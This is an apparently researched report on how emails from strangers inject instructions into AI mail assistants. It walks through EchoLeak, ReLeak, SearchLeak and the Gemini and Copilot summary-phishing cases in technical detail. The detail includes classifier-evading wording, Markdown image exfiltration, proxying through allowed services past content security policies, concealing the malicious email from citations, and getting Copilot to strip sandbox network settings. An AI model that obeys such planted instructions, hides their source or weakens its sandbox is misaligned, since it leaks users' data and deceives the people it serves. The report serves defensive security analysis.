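# Inbound email as a prompt injection surface for AI assistants

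## How a stranger's email becomes input to an AI assistant

Many email programs now include a large language model, a system trained on text that responds to requests in ordinary language. A mail assistant is any product that uses such a model to read, search or summarize a mailbox. This report calls mail assistants that can also act, for example by sending or deleting messages, email agents. Mail assistants have spread quickly. In January 2026, Google announced several mail assistant features in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, which put Gmail's users at 3 billion. Google also began offering everyone free summaries of long conversations, starting in the United States and in English. In February, Barnes (2026), Gmail's vice president, announced in *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* that some of the same features were coming to companies.

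Anyone can send text to a mailbox, and a language model receives its instructions as text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that a model reads for its user, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that let an attacker extract a user's private data by sending one email.

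Greshake, Endres and colleagues first set out the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), where they listed emails to personal assistants and to mail programs with built-in models among the ways to deliver an injection. They argued that feeding retrieved material to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing it resembles running a stranger's code.

### From the sender to the mailbox

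A stranger can send a clerk in a company's accounts department what looks like a query about an invoice, and needs only the clerk's address to do so. *Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009), a reference description of how internet mail works, lists as a core requirement that the author and recipient need no prior arrangement. This openness is deliberate. Mail is useful largely because people who have never met can write to each other.

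The stranger's mail program hands the message to a submission server, which passes it to one or more transfer servers. The servers use SMTP, the protocol that moves mail across the internet. At the far end, a delivery agent run by the clerk's provider puts the message in the clerk's mailbox (the message store) without the clerk having to do anything. Providers typically filter mail at delivery, though Crocker notes that operators can filter it at many points along the path. The provider checks whether the message comes from the domain it names (sender authentication), estimates whether it is spam or otherwise dangerous, and rejects it, files it in the spam folder or lets it into the inbox.

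The assistant comes in only after that. Crocker uses the term "user agent" for software that works on a person's behalf within the mail service. A mail assistant has the same role as Outlook or the Gmail app. It opens the mailbox with the owner's permission and sees what the owner could see. Crocker's description, written long before language models reached the inbox, also covers user agents that run while the user is absent, such as the out-of-office responder, which he calls "popular and problematic".

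### What a message contains

An email has an envelope and content. Servers use the addresses on the envelope to deliver the message. The content, which lands in the mailbox, consists of a header and a body. The header contains named fields such as From, To, Subject and Reply-To, along with a record of the servers that handled the message. The author fills in most of the fields a reader would look at, including From, and the address in the To field need not match the one on the envelope.

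The body of an email may be a few lines of plain text. More often it is a tree of parts in MIME, the standard for mixed content in mail. These parts can include a plain-text version, a version in HTML (the formatting language of web pages), pictures, attached files, and sometimes another complete email.

A person normally sees only one of the two text versions. Under the rules in Freed and Borenstein's *Media Types* (1996), the sender puts the plainest version first and the richest last, and the receiving program should display the last one it can handle. They thought it critical that users not automatically be shown the same material twice. Microsoft's *Selecting the Primary Message Text MIME Element*, a specification for mail software, likewise ranks HTML above plain text as the source of the message body. So an ordinary mail program displays the HTML and not the plain text. The two are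 supposed to carry the same information, but the sender writes both, and the format doesn't force them to match. If a developer gives the model the plain-text part or the entire raw message, the model may receive text that the recipient never saw.

HTML can also hide text within the version that does appear on screen, for instance by setting it at zero size or in white on a white background. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Ben Gibney of the security company Forcepoint describes a laboratory test using a small Outlook add-in that sent each message to a language model for summary. Gibney emailed it an invoice message containing a hidden instruction. Outlook displayed 537 characters, but the model received 1,009, of which 472 were the injected text. The only visible difference from a clean copy was some extra white space above the sign-off.

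All ten summaries of the doctored message followed the hidden text. That result calls for some caution, because Gibney used one message and one model, deliberately left out every safeguard, and makes no claim about commercial products. The character count is more reliable because it depends on how the software extracts text from the message, not on which model processes it.

### What the model receives

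Between mailbox and model sits ordinary software, often an agent framework, that assembles the model's input and carries out what the model asks for. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, who tested 63 working email applications, write the input at step *t* of a task as

$$C_t = \langle P_{sys},\ I_u,\ M_t,\ \Omega \rangle$$

Here $P_{sys}$ is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's role. $I_u$ is the user's request, such as "find last week's invoice". $M_t$ is the mailbox content the software has supplied by step $t$, which can include message bodies, headers and attachments. $\Omega$ is the set of available tools. A tool call is a request by the model that the surrounding software carries out, such as "send this draft". The model uses these inputs to produce an action, an answer or a refusal.

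The subscript on $M_t$ matters because $M_t$ changes during a task. It may be empty when the clerk types a request, and it fills as the agent searches and opens messages. A stranger's text can therefore enter halfway through, after the clerk has stopped paying attention, and alter what the agent does next.

The stranger writes only part of $M_t$, one of the four ingredients, but according to Willison, language models cannot use a text's origin to treat it as material rather than instructions, because everything arrives joined together. He compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In Gibney's summarizer, a script merged the email's headers and body into one string and sent it to the model under a system prompt of two short sentences.

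Wu and colleagues point out that the system prompt and the model's safety training both work against an injected command that clashes with the assistant's role or is openly harmful. In their trials, stock injection templates succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But this resistance depends on the apparent request rather than on who wrote it, and emails that imitated a fault in the mail system succeeded far more often.

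### Four ways of taking in mail

The most limited kind of assistant summarizes a message or thread that the user has open. In Outlook, according to Microsoft's help page, the user chooses a conversation and selects the summary button, and Copilot scans the thread. Attached PDF, PowerPoint and Word files require a separate click. In Gmail, the summary appears when the user opens a conversation with dozens of replies. In both cases, an attack can't work until the user picks the thread. The damage is also limited because the model only produces text for the user to read, although that text may be false.

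When a user asks an assistant to search a mailbox, software chooses which messages the model reads. In Google's example, a user asks which plumber quoted for a bathroom last year. Gmail scans the inbox, writes an answer and cites the threads it used, a feature limited to paying subscribers at launch (9to5Google, 2026). Many assistants do this with retrieval-augmented generation, which searches documents or mail for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A stranger's email can therefore reach the model even if the user has never opened it.

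A related Gmail feature, AI Inbox, prepares a briefing of tasks and important messages without the user asking a question. Google says AI Inbox identifies the people who matter to a user from how often the user emails them, the user's contacts list, and relationships it infers from message content. Correspondents, including strangers, write much of that content, so the inferred relationships look easier to influence than the other two signals. Google first gave the feature to a group of trusted testers.

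Wu and colleagues list searching, drafting, sending and deleting as the usual mailbox operations of an email agent with tools, and a single user request may trigger several of them. By mid-2026 mainstream office software had such abilities. Collab365's *Microsoft issues security rules for AI agents that can now send emails* reports on security documentation of 30 June 2026 that covers Copilot drafting and sending email and changing calendar entries, and includes prompt injection among the risks. Greshake and colleagues worried early on about programs that both read and send mail, because such a program could pass an injected message on to new victims, as a computer worm does.

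Finally, some agents run whenever mail arrives, without a user prompting them. Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a training course for its agent-building tool, teaches people to set up a trigger that activates when a new email reaches a monitored Outlook inbox. Microsoft's workflow product, Power Automate, also has a trigger that runs each time an email arrives. When a trigger activates, it sends the agent a message, which Microsoft calls the trigger payload, with information about the event and often instructions from the person who built the agent. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that the agent carries out both its general instructions and those in the payload. With an email trigger, the same message can therefore contain both the stranger's words and the builder's instructions. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* states that a published agent reacts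 automatically every time the event occurs, so the stranger also chooses when the agent runs by sending the email.

Such an agent's triggers can use only its builder's credentials, and any action that needs a login must also use them to run unattended. Microsoft warns builders about this before they publish. It also warns that sensitive information in a payload may be exposed elsewhere, as when an agent copies details from incoming emails into database rows. Builders can narrow the conditions that set off a trigger, and administrators can block triggers altogether.

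### What the attacker has to work with

The threat model in Wu and colleagues, which defines what an attacker knows and controls, assumes a remote attacker who knows only the victim's email address and can send crafted emails to it. The attacker has not broken into the victim's device, mail server or account, and cannot control the agent's software or change the system prompt or the user's request. The attacker can therefore influence the agent only through the content of the email. What the attack can achieve depends on the permissions the agent already holds, so an email cannot make an agent delete mail if the agent lacks permission to do so.

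The stranger is a weak attacker by the usual standards of computer security. They do not know which assistant the clerk uses, what the clerk will ask it, or when, and they see no result unless the attack itself sends one back. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and anyone can open an account with a popular assistant and practise on it in private. Some real attackers start from a better position, such as a colleague's hijacked account, but most of the concern about email comes from how little the basic attack requires.

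### The four conditions of a successful attack

For the stranger's email to do harm, four things have to happen in order. The mail system has to deliver the message to a folder the assistant can read (*D*). The software has to select it, meaning that the attacker's text ends up in the model's input (*S*). The model has to obey the text (*O*). And what the model then does has to take effect (*E*): the software carries out a tool call, or a false summary reaches a reader who believes it, or stolen data leaves by an exfiltration channel, which is a route out such as a web address that the software fetches automatically. The chance that one email succeeds is

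$$P(\text{success}) = P(D)\cdot P(S \mid D)\cdot P(O \mid D,S)\cdot P(E \mid D,S,O)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance that the software selects the message given that the mail system has delivered it. The formula is the chain rule of probability and does not assume that the four events are independent.

The probabilities of delivery, selection and obedience are almost certainly not independent, since the same text has to get through every stage. Padding a message with phrases that match many likely questions helps with selection but may make the message look odd to a filter. Disguising an instruction might get it past the filter but leave it too vague for the model to act on. A delivery rate from one study therefore can't be multiplied by an obedience rate from another, unless the obedience rate was measured on messages that would have been delivered.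 Gibney's ten out of ten, for example, estimates only the probability of obedience, and only for one message. He mailed it to a throwaway test account and ran the summarizer on it himself, so he did not test delivery or selection.

Which factor matters most depends on the type of assistant. For an agent that runs on every new email, a delivered message is almost always selected, so the second factor hardly matters. For a summary button, selection depends on whether the clerk opens that thread, and for mailbox search, it depends on what the clerk asks. Adding tools leaves the first two factors mostly unchanged but widens the range of effects that the last factor covers.

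The formula covers a single email, but attackers rarely send just one. Even if each message has a tiny chance of working, an attacker who writes to enough people can still succeed. Repeated attempts on the same mailbox raise the odds more slowly than independent attempts would, because a filter that catches one copy of a message will probably catch the others.

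## How EchoLeak and ReLeak made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported EchoLeak, the one-email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws, and scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account, which Willison was commenting on. The team found a way round each of the four safeguards the email had to get past.

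Copilot answers questions by searching Microsoft Graph, the service that connects an organization's data, and retrieving relevant material from the user's mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees can type questions into Copilot, but outsiders can send email to the mailbox it searches.

The team called EchoLeak a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim only has to use the assistant normally. A one-click attack also needs the victim to follow a link. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which works from Aim's account, assumes an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot to summarize recent mail or find something about a project. It also assumes that the attacker's email, which is plain text with no malware attached, has already got through the spam filter.

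### An email addressed to a person

Microsoft screened incoming email with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. It looks for what Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), and an email it flags should never reach the model. Reddy and Gujral note that a crude email greeting Copilot by name and telling it to drop its previous instructions would have triggered the classifier.

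Aim's researchers wrote their email as if to the human recipient instead. It gave directions about handling certain information and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. The classifier let it through, and the model carried out the directions.

Ravia attributes the classifier's failure to training data. Good collections of real injections are scarce, and an injection can take almost any topic, tone or language, so a classifier is trained on only a small sample of what it has to catch. He thinks detecting an email like this one is difficult but "not completely unattainable".

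The email told its reader to take the most sensitive item from the surrounding documents and earlier messages and build it into a web address. The attacker did not need to know what the company's files contained, because the model had access to them and could select the item itself.

The attack also depended on Copilot retrieving the email. Aim repeated the instructions under a series of headings on common workplace subjects, such as leave and onboarding, to raise the odds that a user's question would bring the message up. The same question could also retrieve data for the attacker to steal. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak*, a commentary from another security firm, describes a user who asks about earnings reports, which leads Copilot to put both the attacker's email and the real earnings data in the model's input. According to Ravia, anything in that input could leak, including the whole chat history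 and details that Copilot loads at the start, such as the user's name and organization. The attack could not reach files that Copilot had not retrieved, unless a later question brought them in.

### A picture that carried the data out

Getting the secret to the attacker was harder. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, and outsiders had no access to its chat window. But Copilot could write web addresses. When a browser requests an address, the server typically logs all of it, including any extra text on the end. So if Copilot writes a link to the attacker's server and appends a password, anyone who follows the link sends the attacker the password, even if the server returns nothing.

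Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window turns into formatted text. Microsoft had a filter that removed links to outside sites from these answers before the user could click on them. Aim found that the filter removed the common form of link, which puts the address next to the visible words, but missed the reference style, which puts the address on a separate line and connects it to the words with a label. It also missed a few variations on the reference style. The chat window displayed the links that the filter missed as working links. A filter like this needs to recognize everything that the display software will turn into a link.

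The attack still required one click, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead of a link. Browsers fetch the images on a page automatically, and the server records the requested address just as it does after a click. Markdown's image notation closely resembles its link notation, including the reference style, and got past the filter in the same way.

The remaining obstacle was the content security policy, a website's list of the places from which the browser may load content. The list that Ravia prints for images in Copilot's chat window has more than two dozen entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services. The attacker's server was not on it, so the browser blocked the image and nothing leaked.

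So the team looked for a permitted service that would fetch an outside address on request. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to a SharePoint site that the attacker ran, which an attacker couldn't count on. Then they found a Teams service that previews web content by retrieving whatever is at a given address. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the address. The content security policy only restricts the browser's requests, so it doesn't control which servers Microsoft's own machines contact afterwards.

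As a fourth safeguard, Copilot normally shows the user the sources behind an answer, which might have led someone to the odd email. Aim's message included an instruction never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would see only something like a broken image.

Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to cause concrete damage needs some qualification. Willison described it as an extended version of a leak already found in a dozen products, where an injection makes a model put private data in a Markdown link. Zenity Labs maintains that the attack path had been public for almost a year. Ravia's own comparison supports a narrower claim. He writes that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or tightly limited what could leak. On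 that reading, the complete chain was new, from an unsolicited email to a log entry on a stranger's server, through defences that most people would have considered good practice.

### What the researchers meant by "LLM scope violation"

Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection but finds the category too broad to help defenders much. He compares it to buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Naming one type separately, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific protection against it called the stack canary. This is a known value placed in the path of the overflow, so the program can detect whether it has been overwritten.

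Ravia proposes a similarly specific name, "LLM scope violation", for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an email from outside the company, and the trusted data were the internal documents that Copilot had retrieved along with it. Ravia likens the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. Someone with few rights who can get such a program to open a file is in effect using the owner's rights.

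Based on this idea, a detector can look for instructions in an email to take material from outside it. Aim's email never mentioned AI, but it contained such an instruction, which Ravia considers the main red flag in the attack.

As a test, though, it would also catch a lot of legitimate mail. A customer who asks what they still owe on their last order is an outsider whose message refers to inside data, and companies buy assistants to do this kind of lookup. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the data went to the sender without anyone agreeing to it. Ravia's definition covers this difference with the words "explicit consent", but doesn't settle how to decide what a user has consented to, which is the hard part. He ends by recommending Aim's own product for blocking scope violations, and gives no figures for how many it catches or how much legitimate mail it stops.

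Willison blames the leak on a combination of three features, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way for data to leave. This implies that a developer can stop the leak by removing any one of them, even if the model remains just as easy to trick. Copilot is meant to combine private data with incoming mail, so the obvious feature for Microsoft to remove was the way for data to leave.

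### From Aim's report to Microsoft's fix

Microsoft took about four months to patch the flaw after Aim reported it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repair work to April. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft finished the patch in May. Microsoft published its notice on 11 June, and Aim published its account the same day.

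Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. They also had nothing they could have done earlier. As far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, and Ravia thought it very likely that any organization using Copilot had been at risk until the fix. (Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected.)

Reddy and Gujral describe some of the changes. Copilot began to strip reference-style links and embedded images from external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external email away from Copilot in some contexts. The first change targets the notation Aim had used. The second goes further because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never reads, but it also can't answer questions about that email.

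### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's researchers became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 they published ReLeak, a set of three more ways for an email to get data out of Copilot. They had used AI agents to generate malicious prompts and test them against Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

The XPIA protections failed again. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed a version "presented as a routine business requirement". The attack made the malicious step look like something Copilot needed to do to finish the user's task. Copilot did not check with the user before sending anything out.

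This disguise differs from the one in EchoLeak, where Aim worded its 2025 email to look like a message between people, mainly to get it past the classifier. In the ReLeak test, Copilot resisted only the direct version, so its resistance depended on how the instruction looked, as in the trials by Wu and colleagues. Both versions came from the same untrusted source and asked for something the user had never requested, so the model should have treated them alike.

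Press accounts also say ReLeak could expose more data than EchoLeak. Aim's EchoLeak email leaked whatever was already in Copilot's context. In ReLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Copilot could follow the email's instructions to retrieve further information that the employee had permission to see, including emails, documents and financial data.

The three chains differ in how the data leaves:

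| Route out | What contacts the attacker's server | CVE number | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | Bing, after the browser loads the image | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot creates | A Microsoft background service that processes the file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Python code that Copilot runs | The code itself | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

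The image chain is close to a rerun of EchoLeak with Bing in place of Teams. (TechRadar names Teams here, but Infosecurity Magazine and the Italian outlet Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name Bing. TechRadar also describes the content security policy as Microsoft's response to EchoLeak, although it was one of the safeguards that EchoLeak got past.)

In the document chain, Copilot writes a file containing a link with the stolen data in its address and saves it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's systems then process the file and visit the link. According to Punto Informatico, this can happen after the conversation has ended. A filter on Copilot's answers would not catch the leak because the chat window doesn't need to display anything, and the content security policy doesn't apply because no browser is involved.

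The last chain uses the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run small programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft runs this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks outgoing network traffic, according to its documentation. According to TechRadar, the sandbox contained settings for routing programs' traffic through an intermediary, and when Cato had Copilot remove those settings, the code connected directly to the internet. If that account is right, part of the barrier consisted of settings that the confined program could change.

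EchoLeak and the image and document chains all rely on automatic fetching. A component retrieves an address without the user asking, and an attacker who can influence the address can write data into it. The browser started the fetch in EchoLeak, and a file service started it in the document chain. Office software has many components like this, because people like to see pictures, link previews and search results without waiting. The code interpreter belongs to a newer and more worrying group, because it let Copilot make requests directly, without going through another service.

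According to Punto Informatico, Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. By those dates, Microsoft closed the code interpreter route within about seven weeks and the other two in roughly twelve to sixteen. Each chain worked independently, so closing one left the others open. Infosecurity Magazine notes that an attacker could combine them in a larger attack, but Cato did not demonstrate this.

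Infosecurity Magazine quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Neither it nor TechRadar quotes a response from Microsoft. Cato sells AI security, but its criticism is fair about how attacks get in, since Copilot could still follow instructions in an email from a stranger. The record on stopping data from getting out looks more mixed. Microsoft did close EchoLeak's route, so the researchers had to find others, but two of the three new routes came from abilities Copilot had gained in the meantime, such as creating files and running code.

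### SearchLeak puts the instruction in the link

Six months before ReLeak, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes another attack chain in Copilot that ended at Bing. It targets Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Copilot that looks through a company's mail, meetings and files. SearchLeak is sometimes listed with EchoLeak as an email attack, but email plays a much smaller part in it because the email only delivers a link, which could just as well be sent in a chat message.

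The link goes to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that look for suspicious websites have little reason to block it. Copilot's search page, like many others, accepts a query as part of the address. Varonis found that Copilot searched for this text and also followed any instructions in it as soon as the page opened. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection.

In the notation of the previous section, the stranger's text arrives as $I_u$, the user's request, rather than as part of $M_t$, the mailbox content. Copilot never has to read the attacker's email. Treating retrieved mail with suspicion would therefore not stop SearchLeak, because the instructions appear to the model to come from the user, the one party it is supposed to obey.

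With EchoLeak, the attacker had to wait for the victim to ask a question that happened to retrieve the email, and got whatever else that question had retrieved. SearchLeak lets the attacker write the question and so decide what Copilot looks for, but the victim has to click, and can see Copilot "thinking" for a moment about something they never asked.

Varonis still needed a way to get the data out. To stop the browser from acting on dangerous formatting in its answers, Copilot wrapped the formatting in a code block, which displays as text. But it did this only when the answer was complete. Because answers appear on screen a bit at a time, the browser briefly treated an unwrapped image instruction as real and requested the image before Copilot applied the wrapping. Varonis recommends cleaning up the output as it is displayed.

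The content security policy allowed Bing, which has a search-by-image feature that fetches a picture from a given address. Bing's servers therefore passed the data on to the attacker. Getting someone else's server to make a request on an attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery, and web security people have known about it for more than a decade. In its demonstration, Varonis stole the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain the one-time codes that websites send to confirm a login.

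The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in June 2025 already included Bing, and Aim had shown with Teams and SharePoint that a permitted service could leak data if it fetched outside addresses. A year later Varonis did the same with Bing, and advised security teams to check such lists for services of this type. Cato then reported its own Bing route to Microsoft in July or August 2026, after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. The press accounts of ReLeak name Bing but not the feature, so the two routes may have had different causes. Still, three findings in a row used a service on the same kind of list, which suggests that Microsoft was fixing individual routes without fixing the list's basic weakness.

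Varonis had already found a similar link-based attack, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. It later disclosed another, CoSnitch, which Microsoft tracked as CVE-2026-24301. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that the CoSnitch researchers worked out how to get past Copilot's restrictions partly by asking Copilot why it had refused them.

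### From one working chain to the odds of an attack

A vendor's confirmation of a flaw is strong evidence that an attack was possible. Microsoft had access to Copilot's code and commercial reasons to dispute a false report, but it issued patches. The severity details in Genevois Informatique's copy of the EchoLeak record include a field for how certain the report is, which Microsoft set to "confirmed". This confirmation matters more because outsiders can no longer test the vulnerable version of Copilot, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers. Reddy and Gujral therefore had to rely on Aim's description.

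None of this evidence shows how likely a given email is to succeed. Aim reported that Copilot retrieved its email in response to questions on various topics, but not how many questions the team asked or what share of them worked. In press accounts, Cato's comparison of the blunt instruction with the "business requirement" consists of one refusal and one success, and a language model can respond differently to the same text on different tries. It's unclear how many prompts Cato's AI agents tried before they found one that worked. Researchers looking for flaws stop when they find one and, reasonably, report the attempt that succeeded. The case study's threat model assumes the email is delivered, which leaves no evidence for the first factor in the formula for a successful attack.

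The severity scores don't fill the gap either, though people often read them as if they did. They come from CVSS, a formula that combines ratings of how an attacker reaches a flaw, what the victim must do and how much harm can follow. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, the same score listed in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both organizations rated the attack as easy and needing no help from the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the affected component, and that it allowed some tampering with data as well as disclosure.

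The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score measures how many people would click, but a disagreement over whether the attack requires action by the victim could alone produce a gap of that size. In the database's ratings for EchoLeak, changing "no action by the victim" to "action required" lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5.

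A flaw like EchoLeak also may not have a single success rate. Copilot is a hosted service, so a weakness in its link filter or content security policy would normally affect many customers at once, and a patch removes it for all of them. An attacker who knew the attack chain presumably had good odds in February 2025, but the same email would have achieved nothing by June, so an average success rate would not describe either period.

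Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak in January 2025 and had reported SearchLeak and ReLeak by August 2026. In all three, Copilot treated a stranger's words as instructions. These flaws are strong evidence about Copilot but weaker evidence about its competitors. Copilot attracts researchers because so many companies use it, so a lack of published flaws in other assistants could simply mean that fewer people have looked. Ravia argues that the design weaknesses behind EchoLeak exist in other assistants that search private data, though his team demonstrated the chain only on Copilot.

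## Emails that falsify an AI summary

EchoLeak, ReLeak and SearchLeak all needed a way to send data out. A mail assistant that only summarizes may not have one, but an injected email can still change its summary. Whether the attack works then depends on how the reader responds to the summary.

### A false password warning in Gmail

On 10 July 2025, 0DIN published an attack of this kind on Gemini for Workspace, the assistant built into Gmail and Google's other office software. Mozilla founded 0DIN in 2024 to reward researchers who find flaws in AI models. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) gives the fullest account of the attack.

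The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with white, zero-size text hidden in its HTML. The hidden text is an instruction for Gemini to end its response with a particular warning. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini follows the instruction. In the demonstration, it ended its summary with a false warning that someone had compromised the user's Gmail password, along with a phone number to call and a reference code. Anyone who called would reach the attacker, who could then talk them into giving up their password.

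The email needs no links or attachments, which security tools commonly inspect. Figueroa also claims that spam filters see only harmless prose, but he describes no delivery test, and a filter that reads the HTML can read the hidden text too.

The hidden passage was also inside a tag that made it look like an administrator's instruction. Figueroa thinks the tag led Gemini to give the passage higher priority, and several news outlets repeated this explanation. It may be right, but he doesn't report trying the attack without the tag, or how often it worked with the tag.

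Google had known about the basic problem for some time. Martin and Yeung (2024), in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, describe a very similar attack by the security company HiddenLayer. They emailed themselves a message with an instruction in white text, and when they asked Gemini about it, Gemini gave a false password alert and a web address resembling Google's. They had replaced the full stops in the address with a similar Arabic character so that it would not turn into a link before Gemini repeated it. Their email also told Gemini not to reveal what the message contained. 0DIN's version left the real summary in place, which probably makes the false alert less conspicuous. Google did not treat HiddenLayer's finding as a security issue and closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

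0DIN considered the flaw only slightly more serious. Its formal entry, *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), lists the severity as medium and the social impact as "Level 2: Moderate Risk", a level for misinformation and low-stakes safety risks. Figueroa reasons that an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each victim still has to do something. The entry credits the researcher blurrylogic and gives a disclosure date of 4 February 2025, five months before publication.

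In Google's emailed reply, reported in IT Brew's *In summary researcher demos prompt injection attack on Gemini* (2025), Google Workspace spokesperson Ross Richendrfer called prompt injection a "continued priority" and said that Google trains its models against such attacks, using exercises in which its own testers play the attacker. He did not mention a fix for this flaw. Google also told Kovacs, in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*, that it had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in real attacks.

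Google (2025) had already described its defences in June, although Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) presents them as a response to 0DIN. If Figueroa was right that the technique still worked on 10 July, those defences were not enough to stop it. One of them removes suspicious links from summaries, but it would not remove a phone number.

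### Permiso's tests of three Copilot interfaces

Copilot had a similar weakness. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* reports a 2024 conference talk in which researchers used hidden code in an email to make Copilot give false answers. Permiso Security's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, describes a more detailed test of injected emails on three interfaces that offer Copilot summaries: the summary button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside an Outlook message, and Copilot in Microsoft Teams.

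Permiso first used a short email with an obvious instruction to add a harmless phrase to the end of the response. Outlook's summary button flagged the email and refused to summarize it. Permiso then put the instruction at the end of a longer, more natural message. The button became less predictable, sometimes giving a normal summary and sometimes letting fragments of the injected text through. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused, but sometimes complied, depending on the email program. Teams was the most susceptible, producing a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

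Turning a harmless phrase into an attack took a small change. Permiso got Copilot to add an "Action Required" notice to a summary, with a warning about a sign-in from an unknown device and a link for securing the account.

Permiso's results can't be converted into success rates, because it uses phrases like "in most cases" and gives no number of trials for any interface. Its ranking only describes what the testers saw. The interfaces plausibly differ, since each can have its own instructions and filters around the model, but a handful of attempts could also produce a ranking like this by chance. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News points out that other Copilot apps are not necessarily safe just because they are missing from the list, since Permiso either did not examine them or did not report on them. Permiso also did not measure whether such an email gets past spam filters or whether any employee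 would fall for the notice.

One of Permiso's tests went beyond a false notice. The injected text led Copilot to look up recent Teams messages while summarizing the email and put some of their content in a link the attacker had supplied. Clicking the link would leak that content, as in the one-click form of EchoLeak. Permiso observed Copilot retrieving the messages and building the link. It describes the complete theft as realistic though not guaranteed, because success depends on the user's permissions, how the program displays links and the company's other security controls.

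Permiso reported this to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days and finished rolling out a patch on 11 March. It traced part of the problem to the way certain programs displayed and handled links. Fixing that would make the theft harder, but a false warning with a phone number doesn't need a working link.

### Why people might believe a summary

A phishing email normally contains signs that companies train employees to look for, such as an unfamiliar sender or a link to an odd address. In an AI summary, the same text appears in the assistant's usual layout and wording, next to a correct account of the message. Permiso argues that people have learned to distrust emails but "have not been trained to distrust Copilot's summary panel". A warning about a Gmail password also seems plausible in a Google product.

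Checking the original message may not help much either. It shows no warning, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Google had noticed something they had missed and added the warning itself.

This explanation is convincing, but neither Permiso nor Figueroa tested it on people. A brief search turned up no user study of trust in AI summaries of email, though one may exist. The closest experiments involve other tasks, and their results are mixed.

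*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) examined how people check answers written by an AI. Some participants had only the source document as a PDF, while others also had an explanation written by a language model. Those with the explanation accepted the AI's answers more often and were worse at spotting its errors. They did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the other kinds of supporting material, but they trusted the AI more. This suggests that fluent supporting text can make people less vigilant even when they aren't especially impressed by it. However, the errors in the study were ordinary mistakes about documents, not attempts to frighten participants into making a phone call.

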